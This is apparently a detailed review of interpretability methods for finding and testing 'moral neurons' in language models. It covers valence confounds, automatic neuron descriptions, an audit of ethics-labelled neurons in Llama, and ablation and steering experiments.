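| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | not tested | not tested | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Sentences about a hot bath and a dead rat hardly changed OLMo 3.1 32B's ratings of a watch's price, but they changed Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings even more than sentences about kidney donation and fake cancer medicine did. Evidence that a neuron or direction is selective for morality in one model may therefore not apply to another, even if both models show the same effect on the original sentences.

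The grammar result is also compatible with a larger role for valence than the significance tests suggest. With 68 sentences, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant, so 0.21 falls short even though it may be real. All 11 correlations were positive. The neutral scenarios probably also cover a narrower range of valence than the moral ones, since a dead rat is unpleasant but less so than a planned massacre. A narrower range tends to give a smaller correlation, so this test may underestimate how much valence contributed to the original effect.

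The second test addresses this by varying both morality and valence in new scenarios, which pair good acts with bad luck and bad acts with good luck. In one version of a scenario, a market trader sells almost nothing all morning but runs after an old man who has overpaid by twenty. In the other, a tour bus brings plenty of customers, and the trader keeps the extra money. Claude rated both versions 5.0 for valence, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8. This shows that Claude can rate the two properties differently when the sentences allow it.

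Across the new sentences, the correlation between morality and valence fell from 1.00 to 0.57 in the grammar set and to 0.67 in the price set. In Qwen2.5 7B, controlling for valence reduced the correlation between moral and grammar ratings from 0.38 to 0.30. The correlation between moral and price ratings was 0.45 before controlling for valence and 0.46 after. So even in a model whose price ratings respond strongly to valence, morality seems to have a separate effect.

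An adjustment like this removes the effect of valence, or pleasantness, only as well as the ratings measure it. If a neuron responds only to valence, valence has a correlation of 0.57 with morality, and 20% of the variation in the valence ratings is random error, the neuron will still have a correlation of about 0.30 with morality after the adjustment. The study also found a correlation of 0.30 after adjustment, but random error is a harder explanation to support there because the correlation was only 0.38 before it. If valence were the only cause, the same amount of error would leave a correlation of about 0.11. But Claude supplied all the valence ratings, and any systematic difference between its ratings and people's would matter more than random error.

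The researchers conclude that the confusion reflects moral value rather than general valence. This is fairly convincing as a claim about the main cause for grammar ratings, though valence probably contributes too. It is too strong for price ratings, because valence alone reproduced the effect in several models. The valence tests covered only the models' ratings. The researchers did not repeat the measurements of directions, or the reversal, with sentences that separate morality from valence, and they did not study individual neurons. So a model's ratings could depend on morality specifically even if most of its candidate "moral neurons" respond to valence.

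### Which distinctions appear first in training

The order in which a model acquires moral and sentiment distinctions may also provide evidence. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 37 saved versions of OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps from the start of training to step 36,000. The probes used whole layers of the residual stream, not individual neurons. The table gives the first version in which their accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 70%. The last column gives the accuracy of a word-only classifier.

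| Distinction | Example of what changes | First reaches 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moral or neutral | betrayed / greeted | step 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| positive or negative sentiment | excellent food / terrible food | step 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| moral or immoral, with milder words | lying to protect / lying to humiliate | step 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
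| grammatical or ungrammatical | handed the finished report / handed finished the report | step 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The order exactly matches the last column. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, the more easily the answer can be identified from single words, the earlier the probes succeed. The results therefore don't establish that OLMo learns about morality before sentiment, since "betrayed" may simply be easier to learn than "terrible". The first two distinctions are also only one saved version apart, and Reblitz-Richardson ran each with a single random split of the data. For the milder moral pairs, four different splits gave results between steps 4,000 and 7,000.

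The first two rows also measure different things. Emotional intensity alone could distinguish moral text from neutral text, but not positive text from negative text.

A difference in timing could be informative under stricter conditions. Suppose that at some point in training a probe can distinguish moral from immoral sentences, while a valence probe does no better than guessing on sentences matched for topic and for how much their words reveal the answer. There would then be no linear valence signal for the moral probe to rely on. This would apply only to that stage of training, and neurons in the finished model could still combine morality and valence.

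The same experiments give better evidence that OLMo responds to more than loaded words. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of the four kinds of milder pair and tested them on the fourth. In the final model, the probes averaged 85%, compared with 60% for a word-only classifier. This generalization to the untrained kind was absent at the start of training, appeared mostly between steps 2,000 and 9,000, and then stayed fairly stable.

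One kind of pair also helps separate sentiment from the other two properties. In the pair about the last loaf of bread, the more negative word, "hungry", is in the moral version, and "wealthy" is in the immoral one. In the pair about lying, the more negative word, "humiliate", is in the immoral version. A probe that had learned only the sentiment of the changed words should get most pairs like the bread one wrong, yet accuracy was at least 80% whichever kind Reblitz-Richardson left out of training. If the other bread-like pairs resemble this one, the probes detect more than word sentiment. They could still be detecting valence, since feeding a hungry person is more pleasant than giving bread to a rich one.

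### Testing individual neurons

No recent preprint appears to vary morality and valence separately while recording single neurons, though such a study may exist elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether any reported moral neuron would pass the two-by-two test.

A quick first check needs only two kinds of statement pairs. A neuron that responds to positive wording will activate more strongly on the moral statement in "She helped her friend" and "She betrayed her friend", but on the immoral one in "It's wrong to betray a friend" and "It's fine to betray a friend". This check can't rule out valence, because both statements in the second pair mention the same unpleasant act.

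The market-trader sentences are a good starting point for valence, but one weakness for studying neurons is that the good or bad luck comes before the moral choice. A neuron that responds to the pleasantness of the most recent event could ignore the luck, and it would look like a moral neuron if running after the old man registered as more pleasant than keeping his money. Putting the luck after the choice in half the sentences would help detect this.

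The other weakness is that valence depends on point of view. Keeping the money is pleasant for the trader but unpleasant for the old man. Wrongs usually have a victim, so even if moral and immoral sentences are matched for overall pleasantness, the immoral ones will tend to turn out worse for the other person. Researchers could collect separate ratings for the narrator, the person affected and the reader. They could also include wrongs that do no damage, such as a failed attempt at theft, and accidents that hurt someone but are nobody's fault.

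The number of texts needed depends on how many neurons a study tests. Suppose the neuron whose activation is 0.10 higher for moral text has a standard deviation of 0.5 among texts of the same kind. A search through all 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with a Bonferroni correction would need about 700 texts of each of the four kinds for an even chance of detecting that effect. Testing only 100 candidates selected by earlier work would need about 300 of each kind. The valence effect of 0.50 would be obvious with far fewer, so a small study could easily find that a candidate responds to valence and miss a weaker response to morality.

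## Working out what a candidate neuron responds to

Researchers usually start by labeling a candidate neuron with a short description of the text that activates it. Language models now write most of these labels, because people would take too long to read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### From examples to a label

The standard method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older model GPT-2. The research lab Transluce later adapted it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, describe the steps:

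1. Run a large collection of web pages and chatbot conversations through the model, and keep the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show a language model 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most activating words highlighted, and ask what they have in common. Repeat this to get 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Give each description to a simulator, a second language model that sees the description but not the neuron's activations. The simulator predicts the activation on every token of 25 new excerpts, using a scale from 0 to 10. Twenty of these excerpts activate the neuron strongly, and five are random.
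4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and keep the description with the highest score.

Neurons in Llama models can have positive or negative activations, so Choi and colleagues wrote a separate description for each sign. One neuron has its strongest positive activations on text about the east coast and its strongest negative ones on text about the Pacific Northwest. A neuron could likewise have a description related to morality for one sign and an unrelated description for the other.

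The scoring step can rule out a plausible but wrong description. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, so the neuron apparently responds to spelling.

Scores vary widely. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the GPT-2 descriptions scored poorly, but that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. On a sample of 100 Llama neurons, descriptions from Choi and colleagues averaged 0.61, and those from a human expert averaged 0.55. With a simulator that had no special training for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so scores from studies that used different simulators are not comparable.

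### How a neuron can earn the label "moral"

Suppose a neuron's strongest examples all resemble "The bishop told the court that the killing was a moral outrage." A language model could reasonably label it "moral condemnation". But the neuron might respond only to the word "moral", to religious prose or to courtroom talk. These sentences would help tell the possibilities apart:

| Test sentence | Responds to the word "moral" | Responds to religious prose | Responds to courtroom talk | Responds to wrongdoing |
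|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moral of the story is to book early. | high | low | low | low |
| The choir sang a psalm before communion. | low | high | low | low |
| The court adjourned until Tuesday. | low | low | high | low |
| She read her flatmate's diary aloud at the party. | low | low | low | high |

A real test needs many sentences of each kind, because a single sentence could activate the neuron for some other reason. If the neuron is polysemantic, more than one kind may activate it. If no kind activates it, the neuron may respond only to a combination of these properties, or to something else in the original examples, such as formal reported speech.

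The automatic score may not distinguish between these possibilities. In the next table, a hypothetical neuron responds almost only to the word "moral", and a simulator predicts its activations from two different labels.

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted from "moral issues" | Predicted from "the word 'moral'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| moral | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| courage | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
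| rain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| betrayed | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| embezzled | 0 | 8 | 0 |

On the first four tokens, the wrong label scores 0.95 and the right one scores 0.99. Adding "betrayed" and "embezzled" lowers the wrong label's score to 0.56 but leaves the right one's at 0.99. The wrong label's score therefore depends on whether the test excerpts include wrongdoing that doesn't activate the neuron.

Random excerpts seldom describe a wrong without using the word "moral". If 1% of excerpts do, five random excerpts have only a 4.9% chance of including one. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* about a neuron that responds to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The strongly activating excerpts may help a little, since writers who use the word "moral" often mention particular wrongs nearby.

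Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions of GPT-2 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model list words and phrases that fit each description, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. On average, it activated for only 64% of them. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. They also collected text that did activate the neuron, and only half of it fit the description. This second figure is low partly because the test counted any activation above zero, including weak ones that the descriptions were not written to cover. Still, among these 300 neurons, descriptions with higher scores were not more accurate.

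### What the strongest examples leave out

A label based on the strongest examples can also depend on which texts a researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 units in the language model BERT. The units were coordinates of the vector that BERT produces for a sentence, not neurons in the sense used here. For unit 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents or other objects. On average, a unit's top sentences showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

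A pattern in a neuron's top sentences doesn't show that the neuron is special, because sentences that lie far along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A moral label based on web pages should at least also fit the neuron's responses to novels, news reports and chatbot conversations.

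A neuron's weaker activations can reveal a second role. In an image-recognition network, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found a neuron that activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a case where examples with mid-range activations revealed a known bias in an image model, but those with the highest activations did not.

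To check for this in a language model, a researcher can sort a neuron's activations into bands and read random examples from each. Suppose a neuron activates on 1,000 texts:

| Activation | Texts | Texts about morality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 to 8 | 100 | 40 |
| below 4 | 890 | 90 |

The label "morality" fits 90% of the strongest examples but only 14% of all the texts that activate the neuron. This gap matters for a candidate neuron from a study like COAI's, which also used GPT-4 to describe neurons. Short, ordinary statements may never activate the neuron as strongly as the excerpts used to label it, so the label may describe behaviour that played no part in its selection. The researcher should therefore also read the statements used to select the neuron, especially the pairs with the largest differences in activation.

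The texts that activate a unit most strongly can't show which similar texts fail to activate it either. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this for sparse-autoencoder features. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it, asked the model for ten similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, most responded to more than half of the new texts, but 82 responded to half or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

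People rated 79% of a sample of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it, so the new texts were not the problem. The same test would work for neurons. A neuron whose top examples all describe betrayal might respond to only a few kinds of betrayal, and someone using it to monitor a model would miss the rest.

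Balanced test sets can make overly broad descriptions look accurate. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested features that respond to words beginning with a particular letter. Descriptions such as "contains the letter" scored highly when the test sample had equal numbers of tokens from each group. Researchers should therefore use near misses such as the court and choir sentences, and also check how often the neuron activates on ordinary text.

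### Detecting words and detecting concepts

A vocabulary detector responds to particular words, and a concept detector responds to an idea however the text expresses it. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the influence of word and meaning on neurons in nine models. They took 407 words with several meanings, such as "bank", and measured how similar the neuron activations were at that word in pairs of sentences. The pairs shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. With "fair", for example, the design looks like this:

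| First sentence | Second sentence | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| The referee made a fair decision. | The judge gave a fair ruling. | word and meaning |
| The referee made a fair decision. | The child has fair hair. | word only |
| The referee made a fair decision. | The judge gave an impartial ruling. | meaning only |
| The referee made a fair decision. | The child has a wooden chair. | neither |

In all nine models, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. This gap shrank in later layers, where the model has done more processing that could identify which meaning applies. In GPT-2, two-thirds of the neurons that responded reliably to a particular word barely distinguished its meanings, and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly.

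These results probably overstate how much moral neurons in general depend on particular words, because Ait Hou and Hwa recorded activations at the word itself. A neuron recorded at the end of a sentence could depend more on meaning. But many moral words, such as "right", "wrong", "just" and "good", also have non-moral meanings, as "fair" does. A supposed fairness neuron should respond to the impartial ruling and not to fair hair. The phrases "wrong number" and "just a minute" would be equally good controls.

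Several sparse-autoencoder features (not neurons) on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the internal units of language models, appear to detect particular vocabulary. One automatic method labels a feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct "morality". A second method's description, which mistakenly calls the feature a neuron, says it detects tokens such as "immoral", "unethical", "amoral" and "Machiavellian". These words all judge people or acts, and none describes an act, as "stole" does. The feature is active on 0.009% of tokens, or about one in 11,000. A detector of wrongdoing in general would probably be active more often, since wrongdoing is common in news and fiction.

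Another Neuronpedia feature also has two labels. One lists moral concepts such as altruism, moral courage and moral duty, and the other is "instances of the word 'moral' and its variations". When active, this feature raises the model's scores for "moral", "ethical" and "immoral" as next words. A third Neuronpedia feature, in GPT-2, is labelled "concepts related to moral and ethical discussions" and raises the scores for "morality" and "immoral" by similar amounts. Neither feature seems to distinguish right from wrong. They may still respond to more than vocabulary, because the words a feature promotes are not necessarily the ones that activate it. Running the diary sentence through the models would be a simple check.

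Automatic labels often name a concept when the feature or neuron responds mainly to a single word. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", though the word that activates it most is always "forever". A researcher who sees a label such as "ethical considerations" should check whether the feature or neuron responds to anything besides the word "ethical".

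### An audit of 54 moral prompts

Dasdan and colleagues used Transluce's descriptions to examine which neurons are most active when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers moral questions. Of their 54 prompts, 31 are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it so that it kills one. Fifteen of these vary how the trolley is diverted, from a lever to bribery, and 16 vary the people involved, for example with five children and one elderly person. Another 17 prompts are dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics, and the remaining six are role-playing scenarios.

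Transluce's dashboard lists a neuron if its activation on at least one token is roughly among the highest or lowest 1 in 100,000 for that neuron. Dasdan and colleagues ranked the listed neurons by how extreme their activations were and typically kept 21,000 to 50,000 per prompt. They counted a neuron as ethics-labelled if its description contained any of several dozen words, such as "moral", "justice", "harm", "safety" or "values", but excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense.

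| Prompts | Number | Ethics-labelled share of listed neurons | Median rank of the first ethics-labelled neuron | Average number in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, policy and ethics questions | 17 | 5.1% | 9 | 1.0 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 6 | 5.7% | 9 | 1.0 |
| Trolley problem, method varies | 15 | 5.3% | 3 | 2.1 |
| Trolley problem, people vary | 16 | 5.3% | 3 | 2.0 |

The share of ethics-labelled neurons was about the same for every kind of prompt, but these neurons ranked higher for trolley problems. Much of this difference came from one neuron in layer 16, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and choices about saving people. It was in the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. When Dasdan and colleagues stopped counting it as ethics-labelled, the median rank went from 3 to 6 for one set of trolley prompts and from 3 to 7 for the other. The average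 number of ethics-labelled neurons in the top ten fell to about one, as in the other prompts.

This neuron may simply respond to discussions of the trolley problem, a stock example in writing about utilitarianism. A sentence about a firefighter who can reach only one of two bedrooms would test whether it also responds to choices about whom to save in other settings. A sentence about where the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham was born would test whether it responds to the subject of utilitarianism even when no one faces a choice.

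Moral vocabulary in the prompt did not reliably put ethics-labelled neurons near the top of the list of activations. When the prompt asked the model to order care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity by importance, the highest such neuron ranked 78th. When it asked whether a man should steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife, the highest ranked third. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that concrete harm to identifiable people may matter more than moral words, but they note counterexamples, including a prompt about the role of the United States in the world, for which an ethics-labelled neuron ranked second. Another possible explanation is that the list combines activations on the prompt and on the model's answer, so a neuron could rank highly because the answer contains moral words.

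Prominent labels often matched the setting of the prompt, which Dasdan and colleagues call situational anchoring. A neuron labelled "Override" ranked highly when the prompt involved a software override. This neuron is in the model's first layer, where little processing has happened, so it probably detects vocabulary. The 16 prompts that varied the people all mention a lever, and for seven of them, a neuron whose label concerns pulling levers was among the five highest-ranked neurons without an ethics label. It was in that group for only one of the 15 prompts that varied the method. Some labels, however, did not match the setting. When Transluce grouped neurons with similar descriptions, a sports group was among the ten largest for eight of the 17 prompts in the first set, including some that had nothing to do with sport.

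The 5% figure is hard to interpret because the audit included no non-moral prompts. A request for a soup recipe might produce a similar share, especially since "safety" counts as an ethics word. The word list also omits "betrayal", "cruelty" and "theft", so it misses relevant descriptions. Dasdan and colleagues acknowledge that errors are possible in both directions.

They kept only one response per prompt for each type of data they collected, so they can't separate the effect of a prompt from random variation between responses. Two of their prompts differed only in spacing, yet the first ethics-labelled neuron ranked fourth for one and second for the other, and only six of the top ten neurons were the same. Small differences between individual prompts therefore mean little, but the difference between medians of 3 and 9 is larger and is based on many prompts.

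The model recommended diverting the trolley in 19 of the 31 trolley responses, advised against it in one and made no clear recommendation in 11. The neuron lists came from separate runs, so these verdicts can't be matched with the neurons active when the model produced them. Dasdan and colleagues also didn't change any activations, so the audit can't show whether the ethics-labelled neurons, or the ones labelled "Override" and "junction", affected the verdicts.

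They did not check whether the descriptions were accurate on their prompts. This is a serious limit, because the descriptions rest on each neuron's 10 to 20 strongest examples, while the audit used a much looser cutoff. In a billion tokens of text, a neuron would pass that cutoff on about 10,000 tokens at the upper end alone. Choi and colleagues themselves found neurons with "bible" labels that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. A manageable first step would be to check the ten highest-ranked neurons for each prompt, beginning with the layer 16 neuron that accounts for much of the trolley result.

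## Changing the neurons to see whether moral output changes

A neuron can respond selectively to moral content without affecting a model's answers, because later layers may not use its output. To test whether it affects them, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model processes a prompt, then compare the model's output with that of a normal run on the same prompt. Any difference between the two outputs comes from the change to the neuron.

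Information that is easy to read from a model sometimes has no visible effect on its answers. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) rewrote 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* to present each act once sympathetically and once with condemnation. A probe on the base Gemma 3 4B model identified the framing 92% of the time, but the framing hardly changed the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" as a verdict. In the model trained to follow instructions, the probe was about as accurate (97%), and the framing changed the verdict strongly. Base models only learn to predict text, though, so the base model's "Yes" and "No" may not have been verdicts.

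Selecting units by correlation can also pick the wrong ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared ways of predicting whether ablating a feature would raise or lower a model's output. Predictions based on probes were correct far less often than those based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the feature.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

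An ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a chosen value, and the result depends on that value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.6 for kind acts and 2.2 for cruel ones, and the model calls an act acceptable if the activation is above 2.4.

| Replacement | Activation for kind acts | Activation for cruel acts | Model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.2 | kind acts acceptable, cruel acts wrong |
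| Zero | 0 | 0 | everything wrong |
| Mean over both kinds | 2.4 | 2.4 | undecided |
| Activation from the opposite act | 2.2 | 2.6 | reversed |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), explains the difference between the first two replacements. A unit's output is its usual level plus variation around that level. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the example, only the variation distinguishes kind acts from cruel ones, so mean ablation is the better test. A researcher who used only zero ablation might conclude that the neuron makes the model approve of things in general. For a neuron that is usually off, the mean is close to zero, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

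Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with one from another text. If that text is unrelated, the resulting mix of activations can itself impair the model. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced the activations of a randomly chosen half of the units inside the attention layers of Mistral 7B, which are not neurons in the sense used here. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, 48% with zero ablation and between 18% and 27% with activations from random text. Each method removed the information from the same number of units, so much of the extra loss with random text probably came from combinations of activations that the model never normally produces. Resampling from the other statement in a minimal pair should do less damage, because the two texts are nearly the same.

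### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for an output. Researchers can test whether it is sufficient with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Suppose a model approves of "She returned the lost wallet" and disapproves of "She kept the lost wallet". Copying a neuron's activation from the "kept" run into the "returned" run tests whether its normal activation is necessary for approval. Copying its activation from the "returned" run into the "kept" run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore approval.

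A common measure of the second effect is

recovery = (patched − kept) / (returned − kept)

where each term is the strength of the model's approval in that run. If approval is 3 for "returned", −2 for "kept" and −1 after patching, the neuron recovers a fifth of the difference.

The two tests can give different results. If either of two neurons is enough to produce approval, ablating only one changes nothing, so neither is necessary. If the model needs both, ablating either one removes the approval, but restoring only one does not bring it back. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant, so it helps to ablate candidates together as well as separately.

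A model's default verdict also affects how much changing its activations alters its output. In *Decoded but Unused*, the instruction-trained Gemma model tended to condemn. Copying the residual stream at layer 20 from a condemning version into a sympathetic one recovered 89% of the difference between their verdicts, but copying it the other way recovered only 52%.

### What to measure

When a question has a one-word answer, the most sensitive measure is usually the difference between two logits, which are the model's raw scores for possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Raising the logit for "acceptable" by 1 relative to "wrong" moves an even choice from 50% to 73%, but moves a 99% preference only to 99.6%. The same change in logits can therefore look negligible as a change in probability.

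Accuracy can fail to show an ablation's effect when a model already gets nearly every answer wrong or right. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested the older model GPT-2 on arithmetic, where it scored 0%, and on copying word sequences, where it scored 99.5%. No ablation could lower the first score, and the second might not change even if the model lost much of its confidence. The same problem arises with moral questions if the model answers nearly all of them correctly.

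However, a logit difference compares only the chosen words. If an intervention makes the model start its answer with a comma, "acceptable" may still have a higher logit than "wrong" even though the model no longer gives a verdict. Researchers can detect this by checking the total probability of the two words. They also need to rule out a general shift toward approval. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) steered models along a direction related to the style of moral reasoning, in cases where following a rule conflicts with getting the best outcome. The effect depended on how the prompt framed the choice, so a general shift toward approval could not explain it.

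Ratings, such as "How wrong was this, from 1 to 10?", can reveal changes in degree that a yes-or-no question misses. But a damaged model may answer 5 every time, which looks like moderate judgment. Free text is closest to how people use language models, but a person or program has to score it and may reward a warm tone rather than a moral judgment.

### Comparisons that rule out other explanations

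Ablating almost any neurons can harm a model slightly, so researchers usually compare the candidate neurons with random ones. For a fair comparison, the random neurons should be in the same layers and add similar amounts to the residual stream on the same prompts. If a candidate's activation is 2, a random neuron's is 0.05 and their output vectors are equally long, zeroing the candidate changes the stream 40 times as much. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies this idea to a vision model, comparing the effect of ablation with that of equally large changes in the same place. Su and colleagues compared their value neurons with the same number of random ones, which is useful but less strict.

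Huang gives an example of a real effect that fails a test of specificity. Ablating five attention heads chosen for their role in copying made the correct word about 34% less likely on new examples. Ablating five random heads from the same layers reduced it by about 5% on average, and none of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the chosen heads. But ablating the chosen heads also affected arithmetic. In about 8% of random draws, the gap between the effects on copying and on arithmetic was at least as large as it was for the chosen heads, and this rose to 27% in a larger repeat, so there is little evidence that the chosen heads matter specifically for copying.

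A harder comparison for moral neurons is with an equal number of neurons selected for valence, using pleasant and unpleasant texts without moral content, such as descriptions of hot baths and dead rats. If ablating the valence neurons changes moral verdicts as much as ablating the candidate moral neurons does, the result is no reason to call the candidates moral. Such comparisons can overturn a result, as when Jamaa and colleagues found that arithmetic units affected answers to questions about beliefs more than the supposed belief units did.

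The same ablations should also go through non-moral tasks and a test of fluency, such as how well the model predicts ordinary text. These hypothetical results would make a good case for the candidates:

| Neurons ablated | Correct moral verdicts | Correct film-review sentiment | Correct yes-or-no facts | Prediction error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 92% | 88% | 2.50 |
| Candidates | 70% | 91% | 87% | 2.51 |
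| Equally active random neurons | 89% | 91% | 87% | 2.51 |
| Valence neurons | 84% | 70% | 88% | 2.51 |

If ablating the candidate neurons had also reduced the score on yes-or-no factual questions to 70%, those neurons would more likely affect how the model answers yes-or-no questions in general.

Ablation has given clear results for other abilities. For each of several domains, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5 32B Instruct with the largest estimated contribution to that domain. In one domain, mean ablation of these neurons lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on the domain's own tasks and by 0.6 points on tasks from other domains. Ablating the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on this domain's tasks by 0.3 points.

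### How damaged text can look less moral

The probe that scored the ablated model's answers in *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models* had learned to tell moral from neutral content, so its score for broken text may mean very little. Here are three possible answers to someone who asks whether to walk past an injured stranger, with made-up scores:

| Answer | Kind of answer | Probe's score for moral content |
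|---|---|---|
| No. She is hurt and frightened, and you have a duty to help her. | caring | 0.97 |
| Yes. Her suffering is her own fault, and you owe her nothing. | callous | 0.93 |
| No the the stranger, and of walk, walk the side. | damaged | 0.15 |

The callous answer scores nearly as high as the caring one because it also contains a lot of moral language, while the damaged answer scores much lower because it contains hardly any. An ablation that reversed the model's moral advice could therefore appear to have little effect, and one that ruined its grammar could appear to have removed its morality. This is a realistic concern because some of the study's ablations did make the text less coherent.

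The score can also fall without any change in moral judgment, because the probe reads activations in the model's final layer. If a researcher scores an answer while the neurons are still switched off, the neurons' missing output can lower the score directly, even if every word is the same. The neurons should be back on during scoring, but the study's description doesn't specify whether they were.

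Researchers can compare the ablated model's scores with those of text damaged equally by ablating random neurons. They can also ask raters to judge the moral advice and the coherence separately, without telling them which answers came from the ablated model. If the advice changes only in incoherent answers, the ablation is not evidence about morality.

### Liga and Yu's steering experiment

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, added to activations instead of removing them. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally …" and "Lying to save face is morally …", and measured which words it was more likely to produce next. They made the 284 pairs by paraphrasing a shorter list and adding openings such as "In general", so the pairs are far from independent.

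Their measure was the margin

m = logit of permissive words − logit of restrictive words

where the permissive words include "acceptable" and "justified", and the restrictive ones include "wrong" and "unacceptable". The effect of steering is Δ, the margin with steering minus the margin without it.

To steer a whole layer, they recorded the output of its feed-forward part at the last token of both prompts in a pair. Let h be this output for the prompt they want to steer and h* the output for the other prompt. The steering direction is

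v = (h* − h) / ‖h* − h‖

which has length one. They steered ten layers at once, spread from the first to the last, by changing each layer's output to

h′ = h + α s σ v / √10

Here α is the steering strength, and σ, the standard deviation of the coordinates of h, scales that strength to the layer. The sign s is +1 or −1. They set s for each layer with a trial nudge, reversing it if the margin moved the wrong way.

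A shift counted as a success if it went in the expected direction and was larger than 0.078 logits. This threshold was the 95th percentile of the shifts produced by steering neutral prompts, such as "The capital of France is …", with strengths of up to 1. At the best strength, 1.2, steering succeeded on 57 of 284 pairs (20.1%).

They then steered only a few "neurons" in layers 28 and 31, near the end of the model. In each layer, they selected the k coordinates where h and h* differed most and changed each of them to

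h′ⱼ = hⱼ + α sⱼ σ

where each coordinate j has its own sign, again set with a trial nudge. With the top coordinate in each layer, they report that 89.1% of pairs flipped. With the top five or the top ten, all of them did. Reversing the nudge reversed the effect in 88.7% of pairs for the top coordinate and in all pairs for the larger sets.

### Why a few neurons seemed to outperform ten layers

Steering a handful of neurons appeared to work much better than steering ten whole layers, which would be surprising if true. Liga and Yu suggest that editing neurons concentrates the causal effect and avoids cancellation between layers, but the two tests also differed in ways that favored the neurons.

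| | Whole layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Layers steered | ten | two, both late |
| Length of the nudge in each layer at strength 1.2 | 0.38σ | 1.2σ for one neuron, 2.7σ for five |
| Signs set by trial | one per layer | one per neuron |
| Threshold for success | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Pairs counted as successes or flips | 20.1% | 89.1% for one neuron per layer, 100% for five |

According to the formulas, the nudge in each layer was about three times as large for one neuron as for a whole layer, and seven times as large for five neurons. Liga and Yu also set the threshold half as high for neurons, because they expected neurons to have smaller effects.

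Choosing each nudge's direction separately matters at least as much. Suppose nudging five coordinates upward would change the margin by 0.03, −0.02, 0.01, −0.03 and 0.02. Together they would change it by only 0.01. If a trial nudges the two coordinates with negative effects downward instead, the total is 0.11, well above the threshold. This works for any coordinates that affect the margin, even if they have nothing to do with morality. The reversals are not much stronger evidence, because a small nudge in the opposite direction will usually have roughly the opposite effect.

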